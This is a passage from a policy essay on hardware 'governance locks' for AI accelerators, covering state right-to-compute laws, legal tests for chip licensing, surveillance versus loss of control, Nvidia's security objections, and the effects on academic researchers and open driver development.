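Around the start of 2026, Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* listed three other states, New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota, as considering similar measures, and reported that Idaho's had failed in committee. Three New Hampshire Republicans had proposed a constitutional amendment providing that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed". Its title included no exception for compelling interests. The House killed the amendment by voice vote on January 7,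 2026, according to LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2026).

Critics say these laws will mostly help large companies that want to build data centres without interference from towns and states. That seems plausible, since such a law is far more likely to be used against a local limit on data centres than against a lock on a chip. No maker would want to design a special accelerator for Montana, which has just over a million people.

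### Why a state can't block a federal lock

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and ALEC's model bill doesn't change this. The bill restricts only state and local government, and one section states that nothing in it displaces federal law. Montana's act has a section on the same subject. If Congress required a governance lock, or if the Chip Security Act led to one, an owner in Montana would have to accept it like any other owner.

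States can also resist federal rules by refusing to help enforce them. In 1997, in a case about background checks for gun buyers, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state officers to carry out a federal programme. Many states have relied on this principle to legalise marijuana while it remained illegal under federal law, which works because there are too few federal agents to police every user. Refusing to help would do very little against a governance lock, because the chip enforces the rule whether or not local police cooperate.

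An owner challenging a federal lock would have to rely on the US Constitution, for instance by arguing that the lock took property without compensation or restricted speech. Owners could also ask Congress to write a test like Montana's into the federal law that created the lock.

### Applying Montana's test to two locks

The test works quite well as a standard for Congress because it separates the size of the danger from the reach of the lock. If the government wanted to prevent anyone from secretly training an AI system that could help make biological weapons, few judges would deny that this is a compelling interest. The government would find it harder to show that a particular lock is necessary and doesn't burden people who have nothing to do with the danger.

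A rule requiring offline licensing on every accelerator would cover the university's server, which would take centuries to train a frontier model on its own. Nearly everyone else with a few chips would be in the same position. Such a rule is not narrowly tailored, because it burdens many harmless owners to reach a handful of dangerous ones.

The government could answer that someone could combine many small servers into a large cluster. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so training a 10²⁶-operation model in that time takes about 29,000 chips, or roughly 3,600 servers like the university's. Exempting small owners would create a supply of unlocked chips if a smuggler could buy these servers from thousands of them. This argument is serious, but it concerns chips that someone gathers together, and a narrower rule could require a licence only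 when that happens.

The alternative is a lock that applies only to very large clusters. The firmware could, for example, let up to 10,000 chips work together freely and require a licence above that. This would affect almost no university, start-up or hospital. 10,000 chips could still reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days, so the government might want a lower limit, but even a limit of 1,000 would not affect most owners. This lock would pass the tailoring part of the test far more easily.

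The lock could still fail the necessity test. Very few companies own clusters of this size, and the buildings are hard to hide because of their power supply and cooling. A government could require these companies to report their training runs and send inspectors to check, which would be less restrictive than a lock. The lock would be easier to justify for clusters that inspectors couldn't reach, such as those in a rival country or built from smuggled chips.

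The government would also have to show that the cluster lock worked. An owner might divide 30,000 chips into four groups, each under the limit, and exchange results between them over an ordinary network. Training would probably be slower. If it were still practical, the lock would burden honest companies without stopping the people it was meant to restrain, and a court couldn't reasonably call it "demonstrably necessary".

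On the evidence so far, a licence for every accelerator would fail Montana's test, at least for small owners inside the United States. A lock on very large clusters could pass if the government first showed that it couldn't find or inspect the clusters that worried it, and that owners couldn't defeat the lock by splitting a cluster up. Neither would be easy to prove, but the government should have to prove both before it gets the power to switch off other people's computers.

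## Whether loss of control is a separate harm from surveillance

A government that inspected data centres instead of locking the chips would restrict owners less but learn more about them. Whether owners should prefer inspection depends partly on whether losing control of a machine is a different harm from being watched while using it. Opponents of chip security proposals often object to both at once, as in the title of Nvidia's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

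Either can exist without the other, though. The university in the earlier example might find any of four kinds of firmware on its second-hand server:

| Firmware | Do outsiders learn about the work? | Can the chip refuse work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Yes | No | The location checks in the Chip Security Act |
| Silent lock | No | Yes | A fixed limit on how many chips can work together |
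| Reporting lock | Yes | Yes | Offline licensing, if the owner has to ask for each renewal |
| Neither | No | No | An ordinary accelerator |

People who design these mechanisms distinguish reporting from blocking. Petrie and colleagues argue that a version of their guarantee processor that only verified claims would give governments no new coercive power. If the processor also enforced rules, whoever set the rules could "very cheaply exert great power" over how people used the chips. But enforcement could be better for privacy, because a chip that prevents a violation doesn't have to report it.

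Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, illustrates a similar difference with traffic lights. A camera at a junction photographs drivers who run a red light, and the police fine them later. A device that sensed the red light and applied the brakes would prevent the offence. Rich calls a legal requirement for such brakes an "impossibility structure". It works without changing a driver's mind, and it restricts everybody, including people no court has ever found dangerous.

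The silent lock is the most useful of the four cases for separating the harms, because it restricts the owner without any surveillance. Suppose the server's firmware stops any job that looks like the training of a large AI model. On Friday evening a climate scientist starts a simulation on all eight chips. At midnight the firmware wrongly classifies it as forbidden training and stops it, and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning. The university has lost 56 hours of computing on eight chips, worth $1,120 at the $2.50 an hour per chip assumed earlier. The scientist has a good complaint, but it isn't about privacy, since no data has left the building and no official knows that the simulation existed.

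Rich recounts that in the 1970s the US federal government briefly required new cars to have an interlock that kept them from starting unless the driver wore a seat belt. The public outcry included complaints about "Big Brotherism", and Congress banned the requirement. The interlock was close to a silent lock. It sent no information to anyone, so drivers can't have resented it as surveillance in the ordinary sense. They may simply have found it annoying, in which case the loss of control was real but not very deep.

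### Interference with someone else's property

On the simplest account, a silent lock takes an entitlement from the owner. It removes some uses of the accelerator, even if it never makes a mistake, but leaves intact the owner's right to exclude others, which reporting weakens. If the label stated the restriction and the price was lower because of it, though, the buyer got what they paid for, and it is hard to call the restriction a harm.

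The complaint is stronger when a seller disables a machine after the sale. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) calls this remote interference, which means altering or deactivating a physical device from a distance, either with a software update or by ending a service the device needs. The paper is about internet-connected products for the home, and it argues that people increasingly understand how these products reduce their privacy but not how they reduce their agency.

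Some lenders fit cars with a device that can stop the engine from starting after a missed payment. One driver alleged that the device routinely disabled the car even when the monthly payments were up to date. The driver had to rig the starter with a screwdriver to get home. This could happen without the lender spying on anyone, because it took only a remote switch and a mistake in the lender's records.

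Crootof also describes how the switch changes the relationship between lender and borrower before anything goes wrong. Repossessing a car used to be expensive, so lenders often called first to negotiate a partial payment or a longer loan. They have less reason to call once software can disable the car at almost no cost. A licensing authority might behave similarly. It would probably call the department before sending officers to collect the university's server, but it would have less reason to call before refusing a renewal, which takes almost no effort.

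Buyers of such products have little legal recourse. Companies mention remote interference in their terms of service, and Crootof argues that this notice defeats the traditional legal claims for interfering with another person's goods. A chip maker could write similar terms, but the university bought its server from a broker and may never have seen them.

Crootof's argument applies only partly to AI accelerators. It concerns households and physical injury, such as from a car that stops in the middle of a junction, but stopping a server rarely injures anyone unless the server is in a hospital. The argument fits best where an authority refuses a licence or a maker changes the rules after the sale. It doesn't apply to a limit that the maker set at the factory, because nobody interferes with the machine after the sale.

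### Living at someone else's discretion

If owning a machine means deciding what it is used for, the university loses part of its ownership even when the authority renews every licence on time. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom supports a similar conclusion without relying on a theory of property.

Pettit's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains it, is that people are free to the extent that nobody has the *capacity* to interfere with them arbitrarily. Philosophers call this freedom as non-domination. The more usual view is that people are free to the extent that nobody actually interferes with them. On that view, a slave whose kind master hardly ever gives orders is fairly free, and becomes freer by learning to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit and others find this absurd, because the master could start giving orders at any time.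 Joseph Priestley made the same complaint in 1769 about Britain's light taxation of its American colonies, writing that a parliament that could make the colonists pay one penny could make them pay their last.

A shortage of computing time is not remotely comparable to slavery, but an authority's power to refuse a licence can affect a university even if the authority never uses it. A department that needs a new licence every month has a reason not to criticise the authority in public. It may also avoid lawful research that an official might find suspicious. A record of refusals would not show these effects, because the authority would not have refused any licences.

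Under Pettit's argument, a licensing scheme is a form of domination only if the power it creates is arbitrary, and philosophers disagree about what "arbitrary" means. On one account, power isn't arbitrary if it is reliably controlled by rules that everyone knows. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has a lot of discretion over interest rates but must use that discretion for purposes that Congress has set. A licensing authority could pass this test if a statute listed its grounds for refusal, set a deadline for its decisions, and gave owners a right to appeal.

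On the other account, a power dominates the people under it unless they control it. Pettit imagines that Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he is carrying out her instructions. A cloud company that locked its own chips to reassure customers would be in Andrea's position. An American university has somewhat less control, though its staff and students can vote for the Congress that created the lock. The operator of a Malaysian data centre whose chips need an American licence has no such vote, and so is closer to the position of Priestley's colonists. The same lock might therefore subject a foreign owner to domination but not an American one.

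Some philosophers think that non-domination is just another name for being safe from interference. If they are right, the university can calculate its loss. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of a wrongful refusal that idles the server for 30 days, which would cost $14,400 by the earlier estimate. The expected loss is $288 a year, and an insurer could cover it.

Pettit replies that some ways of lowering that risk are better than others. Congress could appoint more sympathetic officials or limit by law what officials may refuse. Either might reduce the risk to 2% this year, but only the law would take power away from the officials. A critic can answer that the law is safer over a longer period, which is still a point about probability. For chips, the dispute matters less than it seems, since both sides have good reason to want the limits in law.

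A bigger gap in non-domination is that it doesn't account for how few choices a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a community where fixed, well-known rules govern every detail of life. Nobody there is subject to anyone's whims, but nobody has much choice either. A silent lock with a hundred fixed limits would be similar. On Pettit's account, there is little wrong with such a lock, even though the owner could do hardly anything with the chip. An owner can therefore lose control by being able to do less with a machine or by having someone else decide what they can do with it, and either can happen without the other.

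### Why it might matter that people can break a rule

Lawyers have raised a different objection, that locks can make laws impossible to break. A 2010 post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) summarises the arguments of two internet-law scholars, Jonathan Zittrain and Lawrence Lessig. Zittrain worries that perfect enforcement may lock in mistakes and upset the balance of power between government and citizen. Lessig adds that people cannot practise civil disobedience if the forbidden act is impossible. The post gives the example of Rosa Parks, who would never have got to the front of the bus. Courts would also lose their role, because there would be no offences for them to judge.

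Custers (2023) argues in *The right to break the law?* that legal systems need some violations to develop. Violations and the official response to them can show that a rule no longer has much support. Many Western countries, for example, had stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws by the 1980s and have since repealed them. Courts also use individual cases to find exceptions. A judge can cancel a speeding fine on learning that the driver was taking his wife to the hospital in labour, but a car that cannot exceed the limit would prevent him from getting her there faster.

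Rich argues that citizens may accept a strict law on the understanding that the police won't enforce it every time. Rich therefore rejects part of Mulligan's argument in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (2008), which warns against confusing objections to a bad rule with objections to the technology that enforces it. If patchy enforcement was part of what people agreed to, better technology changes the rule itself. Thomas (2024) suggests that a state has a duty not to enforce its own law to the maximum, although stronger reasons can override that duty.

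These arguments are weaker for accelerators than for buses. Parks broke a rule in public, harmed nobody, and made the injustice obvious to anyone who heard about it. Someone who trains a forbidden AI model does it out of sight, and if the rule is a good one, the model may endanger strangers. The Stanford post asks whether a society that could make murder impossible would decline to do so. Custers also concedes that a right to break the law would be a contradiction, and instead wants officials and judges to have room not to enforce a rule. Custers also wants a public decision about which rules need unconditional obedience, an idea partly drawn from the legal scholar Timo Rademacher. A ban on secretly building AI that could help make weapons would be a strong candidate for such a rule.

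The case for leaving some slack in enforcement is stronger for details, especially numerical limits. If drivers exceed a speed limit for years without crashing, that is some evidence that the limit is too low. If no chip will work in a group of more than 1,000, nobody can find out whether a group of 1,200 would be harmless unless officials allow experiments. A lock also makes the owner wait during a dispute. An owner accused of breaking a rule can often keep the machine running until a court decides, but if a lock has already stopped the chip, the owner has to file the lawsuit and leave the server idle until it ends.

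### Replies from defenders of locks

Defenders of locks have several replies, and each can be tested against two difficult cases. In the first, the firmware mistakenly stops the climate scientist's lawful simulation. In the second, the rule changes after the purchase. Suppose the university bought its eight-chip server when up to 1,000 chips could work together, and two years later an update cuts the limit to four. The server can then run two separate jobs on four chips each, but it can no longer run one job on all eight.

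#### Nobody has a right to unlawful use

An owner who can't train an illegal model hasn't lost anything the law protects. Michael Rich accepts this, and notes that US courts have consistently rejected a legal right to commit crimes. In an op-ed described in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich allows that perfect prevention may be good policy for strict-liability crimes, where the offender's state of mind doesn't matter. He objects to using it for most other offences, where it would threaten people's freedom of thought. A limit on the number of chips is closer to a strict-liability rule, since the firmware only has to count chips.

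The reply doesn't apply to the climate simulation, which was lawful. Mistakes like that would be common if a lock had to classify jobs by their purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches software for security holes. The chip does the same work whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

Even a very accurate lock would mostly stop innocent people if forbidden jobs were rare. Imagine that owners run a million jobs, ten of which are forbidden. The lock catches all ten and wrongly stops one lawful job in every thousand:

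999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 lawful jobs stopped.

About 99% of the jobs it stops are then lawful. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the device blocks lawful conduct and how valuable that conduct is, as Rich says of such devices generally. Briefly delaying a thousand jobs might be justified if it prevents ten disasters, but ruining a thousand experiments to prevent ten minor breaches would not be.

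Rich also points out that the US Constitution can require a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property or liberty. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden they would place on the government. Because a chip can't hold a hearing, Rich wants such devices to record why they acted and to give people a meaningful chance to challenge those actions.

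The reply is also weaker when the rule changes after purchase. Running one job on eight chips was lawful when the university paid for the server. When legislatures restrict things that people already own, owners often get some warning, an exemption or compensation. The EPA couldn't order changes to trucks already on the road, even to relax a rule. A lock that accepts new rules by update would let a government add restrictions without such protections, unless the law that created the lock prevented it.

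#### Companies have weaker claims than people

Freedom of thought and civil disobedience are ideas about persons, and few people would want Amazon to use its data centres for civil disobedience. This reply applies to most of the world's AI computing capacity, which five companies own. It also weakens Pettit's argument, because a person's need to be able to look a regulator in the eye doesn't extend to a company's data centres.

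When a lock stops lawful work, however, the loss often affects people as well as the company, such as the climate scientist or hospital patients whose scans are waiting for analysis. The property argument also applies when the owner is a company, since companies can own things and sue over them.

The reply is stronger when a rule changes after purchase. A large company can lobby for a transition period and pay less for the chips to account for the risk, while the university can do very little of either. Treating all owners alike because large companies own most of the chips would therefore place the heaviest burden on the owners with the best claim to protection.

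#### Cloud customers never had this control

OpenAI and many smaller developers rent their accelerators. A cloud company can refuse their jobs, change its terms or close their accounts, yet these developers still build AI systems. Perhaps owners are asking for control they don't need, since much of the industry does without it.

If the law required a lock in every accelerator, renters would lose a supplier who could fix a mistaken block. When a cloud company wrongly stops a customer's job now, the customer can ask the company to restart it or can switch to a competitor. If the required lock wrongly stopped the job, neither the company nor its competitors could override it.

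If the rules change, renters are usually better off than owners. A customer who pays by the hour can stop paying when the service gets worse, while a university that bought its machine has already paid for all of it. This is a large part of the difference between renting and owning, so owners may still lose something when they lose control of a machine, even though renters never had that control.

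#### A silent lock spares owners from being watched

This reply is the hardest to dismiss, because it is a privacy argument for the lock. If a chip can't break the rule, the government has less reason to demand logs or send inspectors. Rich lists this among the benefits of making crimes impossible. The police have no offence to investigate, so they stop fewer innocent people, and prosecutors can't favour one offender over another. A company with valuable trade secrets might well prefer a limit on its chips to monthly inspections.

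Sparing innocent people a search doesn't resolve every concern about power, though. *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* discusses technology that can detect contraband in a bedroom drawer without anyone opening the drawer or learning what else is in it. The article argues that this is still alarming because a government could punish every violation.

To get the simulation running again, the climate scientist would have to show somebody what it was. A lock that reports nothing therefore protects the privacy of owners whose work it leaves alone, but owners it stops by mistake must either disclose what they were running or leave it stopped.

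The reply is right about changed rules if the maker fixed a silent lock's limit permanently at the factory, because no official can lower it later. But a chip can accept a signed update without sending anything back, so a silent lock may still enforce new rules.

### How reporting and blocking feed each other

Most practical locks would do some of both, and each makes the other more powerful. Licence renewals are an obvious example. In the earlier calculation, a licence for 10²¹ operations lasted about 29 days on a chip running at 40% of its peak speed. The authority can do this calculation in reverse. If the same chip asks for its next licence after 58 days, it has averaged

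10²¹ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 58 × 86,400) ≈ 0.2, or 20% of its peak.

If 20,000 chips belonging to one company started renewing every 29 days instead of every 58, the authority could guess that the company had begun a large training run. Competitors would pay well for that information. A meter that counts clock ticks would reveal less, mainly whether the chips were switched on. Petrie's proposed security blocks would also reveal every restart.

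Information gathered through monitoring can also lead to a block on use. Crootof describes a car loan that forbade the borrower to drive outside four counties. When she fled an abusive husband to a shelter beyond that area, the lender sent a tow truck for the car. Before satellite tracking, the lender would have struggled to enforce such a term and might not have included it. Crootof expects companies to add stricter terms as monitoring improves. A licensing authority that received detailed reports from chips might likewise find new reasons to refuse a licence.

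If a chip shuts down whenever it fails a location check, the people who run the trusted server can disable it by ignoring its requests. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could send these requests anonymously, so that nobody could single out one owner. They admit that an authority might then ignore anonymous requests. They also suggest letting chips use servers run by several countries, which would make it harder for any one government to cut off an owner.

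A lock also creates records that ordinary use would not. Rich observes that devices meant to prevent crime tend to collect data on conduct just short of it. A reporting lock might list the climate simulation among attempts to train a forbidden model, with the scientist's name beside it. Rich also expects pressure to add surveillance later, since a device that limits a car's speed could easily hold a location tracker too.

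However, giving the authority more information can help the owner. If the authority knew what the university normally ran, it might recognise the mistake and release the server within minutes instead of having to investigate first. Owners who want fast corrections may have to give up some privacy, at least until someone finds a way to prove that a job is harmless without describing it.

### Insecurity as a third harm

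A lock can also hurt owners even when the authority is honest and makes no mistakes, because someone else may gain control of the lock. This is Nvidia's main argument in its August 2025 statement. Nvidia says its processors are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and that a kill switch in them would greatly help hackers. It argues that good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can bring down a whole system, and that a kill switch would create such a weakness.

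Nvidia also compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake in case the dealer decides the customer shouldn't be driving. The analogy is a good illustration of depending on someone else's discretion, but it has little to do with hackers, because the dealer holds the remote legitimately and the customer would object even if nobody could steal it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy made a similar security argument about the Chip Security Act as first introduced. It warned that hostile governments could exploit a flaw in the location mechanism to find chips in sensitive American military and government systems. If later rules added a kill switch, attackers might use it to shut those systems down. Blocking therefore brings a different security risk from reporting, because a flaw could let attackers stop machines rather than just gather information.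 The Center also pointed out that older chips could keep their flaws long after newer ones had fixed them, which is a problem for second-hand buyers.

#### The Clipper chip

Both organisations cite the Clipper chip in support of their case. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data. The government would hold copies of the keys so that investigators could listen. Each call carried a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that contained the call's key in a form only the government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw. Clipper was never widely adopted, and according to the Center only one commercial phone used it.

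The comparison with Clipper is loose. Clipper gave the government a way to listen but didn't stop the phone from working, so it was a reporting mechanism, not a lock. The flaw Blaze found let users shut the government out, although the Center says it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The receiving chip checked the access field with a code that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try fake fields until one passed. The call stayed encrypted, and the government could no longer unlock it.

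For accelerators, Clipper is better evidence that determined owners may defeat a control than that outsiders will take it over. It also supports Nvidia's fear of losing sales, since customers had little interest in a product with built-in access for the US government.

#### Nvidia's interests and the answers to its argument

Nvidia had commercial reasons to make this argument when it did. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met with Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. A public denial would help Nvidia keep its Chinese customers, and defeating the proposals in Washington would spare it the cost of building such features. These motives are a reason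 to check Nvidia's security argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

Nvidia's statement contrasts secret or hard-wired controls with optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds a lost phone. The company has since moved partly away from that position with its November 2026 plan to require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking software. That software reports on chips, and Nvidia has not described it as a way to disable them.

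Petrie and colleagues' design addresses part of the objection, because its guarantee processor would be open to inspection and its tamper response would have no remote trigger for a hacker to use. They would also let several states share the power to approve new rules, so an attacker who stole one country's key could not change the rules alone. But public designs still contain mistakes, and a processor with more functions has more places where mistakes can go unnoticed.

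If licences expire, an attacker who stole the authority's private key could issue extra ones, which would help smugglers but wouldn't stop honest owners from working. To stop chips, the attacker would have to keep new licences from reaching them, most simply by knocking the authority offline. If licences lasted 29 days and expired on different dates, about half of the world's locked accelerators would stop within two weeks and the rest within a month. That is slower than the instant shutdown that "kill switch" suggests, and it leaves time for repairs. But it would affect every owner who relied on that authority, except any who had stockpiled licences.

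Ordinary accelerators already have a single point of failure, so Nvidia can't say that its current products are free of them. Anyone who stole Nvidia's firmware key could sign hostile firmware that disabled the company's chips. But the attacker would still have to get the firmware onto each machine, and a cautious owner can wait before installing an update. An owner whose accelerators need a licence to run can't put off renewing it past the expiry date.

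## Effects on researchers

A governance lock could affect researchers who run experiments on accelerators, such as the climate scientist in the earlier example. It could also affect the programmers who write the low-level software those experiments run on, and the security testers who look for flaws in chips. Experimenters mostly need the chip to run any lawful program. Programmers need to change the low-level software and testers need to attack the chip's defences, both of which a lock's designers would find much harder to allow.

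### The chips that academics use

Surveys suggest that most academic groups have only a few accelerators. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. The most common models were Nvidia's A100 (a data-centre chip from 2020), A6000 (a workstation card) and RTX 3090 (a gaming card). Only 10% had access to the H100, then the newest data-centre generation. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer.

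That survey is small and recruited people partly through Twitter and Slack, but published papers give a similar picture. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper between 2022 and 2024. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more, and the A100 was still the most often reported model. Both studies include company researchers, who tend to have more computing power. But papers often understate their GPU use. When Hao and colleagues surveyed first authors about 140 papers, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated.

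Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) has the most recent figures, which also cover authors of every kind. It projects 49,339 mentions of AI chips in this year's research papers. The A100 accounts for about 31% of them, the H100 and its successor the H200 for 20%, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, for 13%.

A lock built into new chips would reach most universities late and stay for a long time. The A100 was still the most common choice five years after its launch. If a locked chip launched in 2028 followed the same pattern, it would be the standard research chip in 2033, when the reason for its lock might be out of date.

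Groups that use gaming cards might be unaffected, since the June text of the Chip Security Act excludes those cards. That exemption may come under pressure as researchers do more with them. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, trained a language model with about two billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on up to 96 RTX 5090 gaming cards. They put the computing cost of the final run at less than $6,900, excluding earlier experiments and data preparation. They also point out that Nvidia already limits one important kind of arithmetic on these cards to half the speed the hardware could reach, and that its licence terms keep the cards off most public rental services.

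Researchers with a blocked chip often can't rent another. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. The earlier suggestion that a university could rent accelerators while waiting for a licence is therefore too optimistic for many departments.

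Some researchers could turn to shared national machines, whose operators would probably deal with the licensing authority for their users. But Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of the users of such machines between 2014 and 2023. The programme that allocates time on many of them has funding only until 2027, and its planned companion for AI research is still being developed. The college with four gaming cards is probably less likely than a large university to have a fallback.

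### Lawful experiments that look unusual

A lock that classifies workloads, like the one that stopped the climate simulation, would have to guess a job's purpose from activity inside the machine, such as the mix of arithmetic, memory traffic, the frequency of data exchange between chips and the job's duration. Its designers would presumably tune it on common jobs. A new experiment may not resemble any of them, because researchers often try something new.

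Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B with a recently developed method for adjusting the model, 8-bit arithmetic from the start, and a setup that limited communication between the cards. A classifier tuned on ordinary data-centre training might not identify this as language-model training, and one adjusted to detect it might stop other lawful jobs that used similar arithmetic.

An average error rate would hide how unevenly these mistakes fell. Suppose a university runs 10,000 lawful jobs a year and the lock wrongly stops 50 of them, a false-block rate of 0.5%. Suppose also that 500 of the jobs are unusual, and that 40 of the 50 mistakes affect those:

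Unusual jobs: 40 ÷ 500 = 8% wrongly stopped.

Ordinary jobs: 10 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 0.1% wrongly stopped.

If the mistakes are independent, a project that needs 20 unusual runs has a 1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81% chance of losing at least one, compared with about 2% for a project with 20 ordinary runs. The maker could truthfully advertise that its lock allows 99.5% of lawful jobs, and most people at the university would never notice the lock.

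The unusual project would have an average of 1.6 wrongful blocks. If each appeal took five days and stopped all other work, the project would lose eight days. Hao and colleagues found a median project length of 123 days, so most groups could manage that delay unless it came just before a deadline. If appeals took a month, the average loss would be 48 days, and a student might sensibly choose a more conventional topic.

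Blocks could also distort results. A student might train a model at ten sizes to see how some behaviour changes as models grow. If the lock stopped the three largest runs, the student could conclude that a trend continues when it reverses at those sizes. Khandelwal and colleagues describe how researchers overestimated how much one feature of CLIP, an influential image model, contributed to its success. More controlled experiments corrected this three years later. Such experiments compare runs that differ in only one respect, so losing a few can spoil the comparison.

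### The PlayStation 3 clusters

Research groups have already lost a function of hardware they owned, although in that case a games company imposed the lock. When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, owners could install Linux on it. The console had a fast processor and cost much less than a scientific computer. Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, linked several consoles to simulate black holes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory later built a cluster of more than 1,700.

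In April 2010 Sony issued a software update that removed the option to run Linux on the PlayStation 3, citing security. A few months earlier, a hacker had announced that he had broken the console's protections. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network and to games that needed newer software. Some owners sued, and Sony eventually settled for $3.75 million.

The research clusters kept running, because consoles simulating black holes didn't need the online network. But Sony had already dropped Linux from its newer, slimmer model, and the Air Force laboratory said that consoles came back from repair with software that blocked Linux. A cluster would therefore slowly shrink as its consoles failed.

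Researchers with licensed accelerators would be in a weaker position, because they couldn't preserve a function by leaving the machines alone. Sony also withdrew the option from everyone after one person's work on the console's security. A licensing authority might be tempted to revoke a special permission for all researchers after a single case of abuse.

### Nouveau and signed firmware

Programmers who write drivers, the software an operating system uses to send work to a chip, have worked with Nvidia's signed firmware for more than a decade. Since 2007, independent developers have worked on Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia's graphics chips, largely by reverse engineering. Anyone can read and change its code, which makes it useful to operating systems researchers and to people who dislike closed software.

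In September 2014 Ritger, an Nvidia engineer, told Nouveau's developers that some functions of Nvidia's new Maxwell chips would be available only to firmware the company had signed. Ritger's message, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* (2014), called the set of restricted functions "pretty small" but predicted that it would slowly grow. Ritger also wanted to find a way for Nvidia to supply the signed files to Nouveau.

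The most damaging restriction was on clock speed. A graphics card often starts at a low speed, and the driver then raises it, a step developers call reclocking. Nouveau had no signed firmware for reclocking the later Maxwell chips and several generations after them. These cards stayed at their start-up speed, which was usually very low, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source*. Nouveau still worked on them, but too slowly for most people to want to use it.

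By 2022 the Nouveau driver project had only one full-time developer. Airlie's *nouveau*, a set of conference slides by an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, attributes this partly to companies hiring its developers away, and adds that work on the driver was hard to justify without reclocking (changing the chip's clock speeds). Getting each new chip to accept its firmware took a lot of time, and when something went wrong, only Nvidia could really debug it. One missing piece of firmware was enough to discourage people who might have improved Nouveau, even without a ban on the driver.

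The situation has since improved for newer chips. Nvidia's GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards contain a small extra processor, the GSP, and Nvidia moved most of its confidential code into signed firmware that runs on it. This allowed Nvidia to publish the source code for the kernel part of its Linux driver in May 2022. Linux 6.7 let Nouveau use the same GSP firmware, so it could finally change the clock speeds of RTX 20 and 30 series cards, as Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reported. Nvidia now requires the open kernel code for its Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms.

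Developers are also writing Nova, a successor to Nouveau that an Nvidia engineer helps maintain. Krummrich and Hubbard presented its progress at a Linux conference in October (*Nova*, 2026). Open Source For You's *NVIDIA Nova Driver Gains Linux 7.3 Support* describes new work on Hopper and Blackwell chips.

Owners of older chips have gained much less. Nvidia's driver documentation explains that its open kernel code can't support pre-Turing chips because they have no GSP. Nova doesn't support them either. Nvidia has said that its R580 drivers will be the last to support Maxwell, Pascal and Volta chips, according to daily.dev. Chen and colleagues found that the V100, a Volta chip, was the most commonly reported GPU in language research until 2022. A university that still runs V100s can keep its existing driver, but neither Nvidia's new drivers nor the new open ones will support its machines.

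This history is mildly encouraging for open drivers on locked accelerators. A lock could sit in the signed firmware while the driver above it stayed open, so a regulator would have little reason to forbid open drivers. But researchers still couldn't experiment with the firmware. They could modify the driver to try a new way of sharing a chip among users, but they couldn't try a new way of managing power if only signed code could control it. Outsiders also couldn't change any function that a governance lock needed to protect, such as the clock that a licence meter relies on.

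### Testing chips for security flaws

Security testers face a legal problem as well as a technical one. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the main US anti-circumvention law, forbids bypassing a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids distributing tools for doing so. Congress was mainly worried about piracy of works such as films and music, but firmware is a copyrighted work too. A tester who bypasses the lock on a chip's firmware to look for flaws may therefore break the law without pirating anything.

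Courts disagree about how closely bypassing a lock must be tied to copyright infringement for section 1201 to apply. Communications of the ACM's *An Emergent Legal Right to Repair Electronic Devices* describes a dispute over data-storage machines that is similar to the case of a locked server. An independent firm bypassed StorageTek's password system to read the error messages it needed for maintenance. The appeals court ruled for the firm by two votes to one, because the firm's actions didn't risk helping anyone pirate the software. Another appeals court has since held that section 1201 can apply even without a link to copyright infringement, so a tester can't safely rely on the StorageTek decision.

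The law contains some permanent exceptions, and every three years the Librarian of Congress adds temporary ones on the advice of the Copyright Office. They cover some of what researchers might want to do with a locked accelerator:

| Activity | Exemption from section 1201 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
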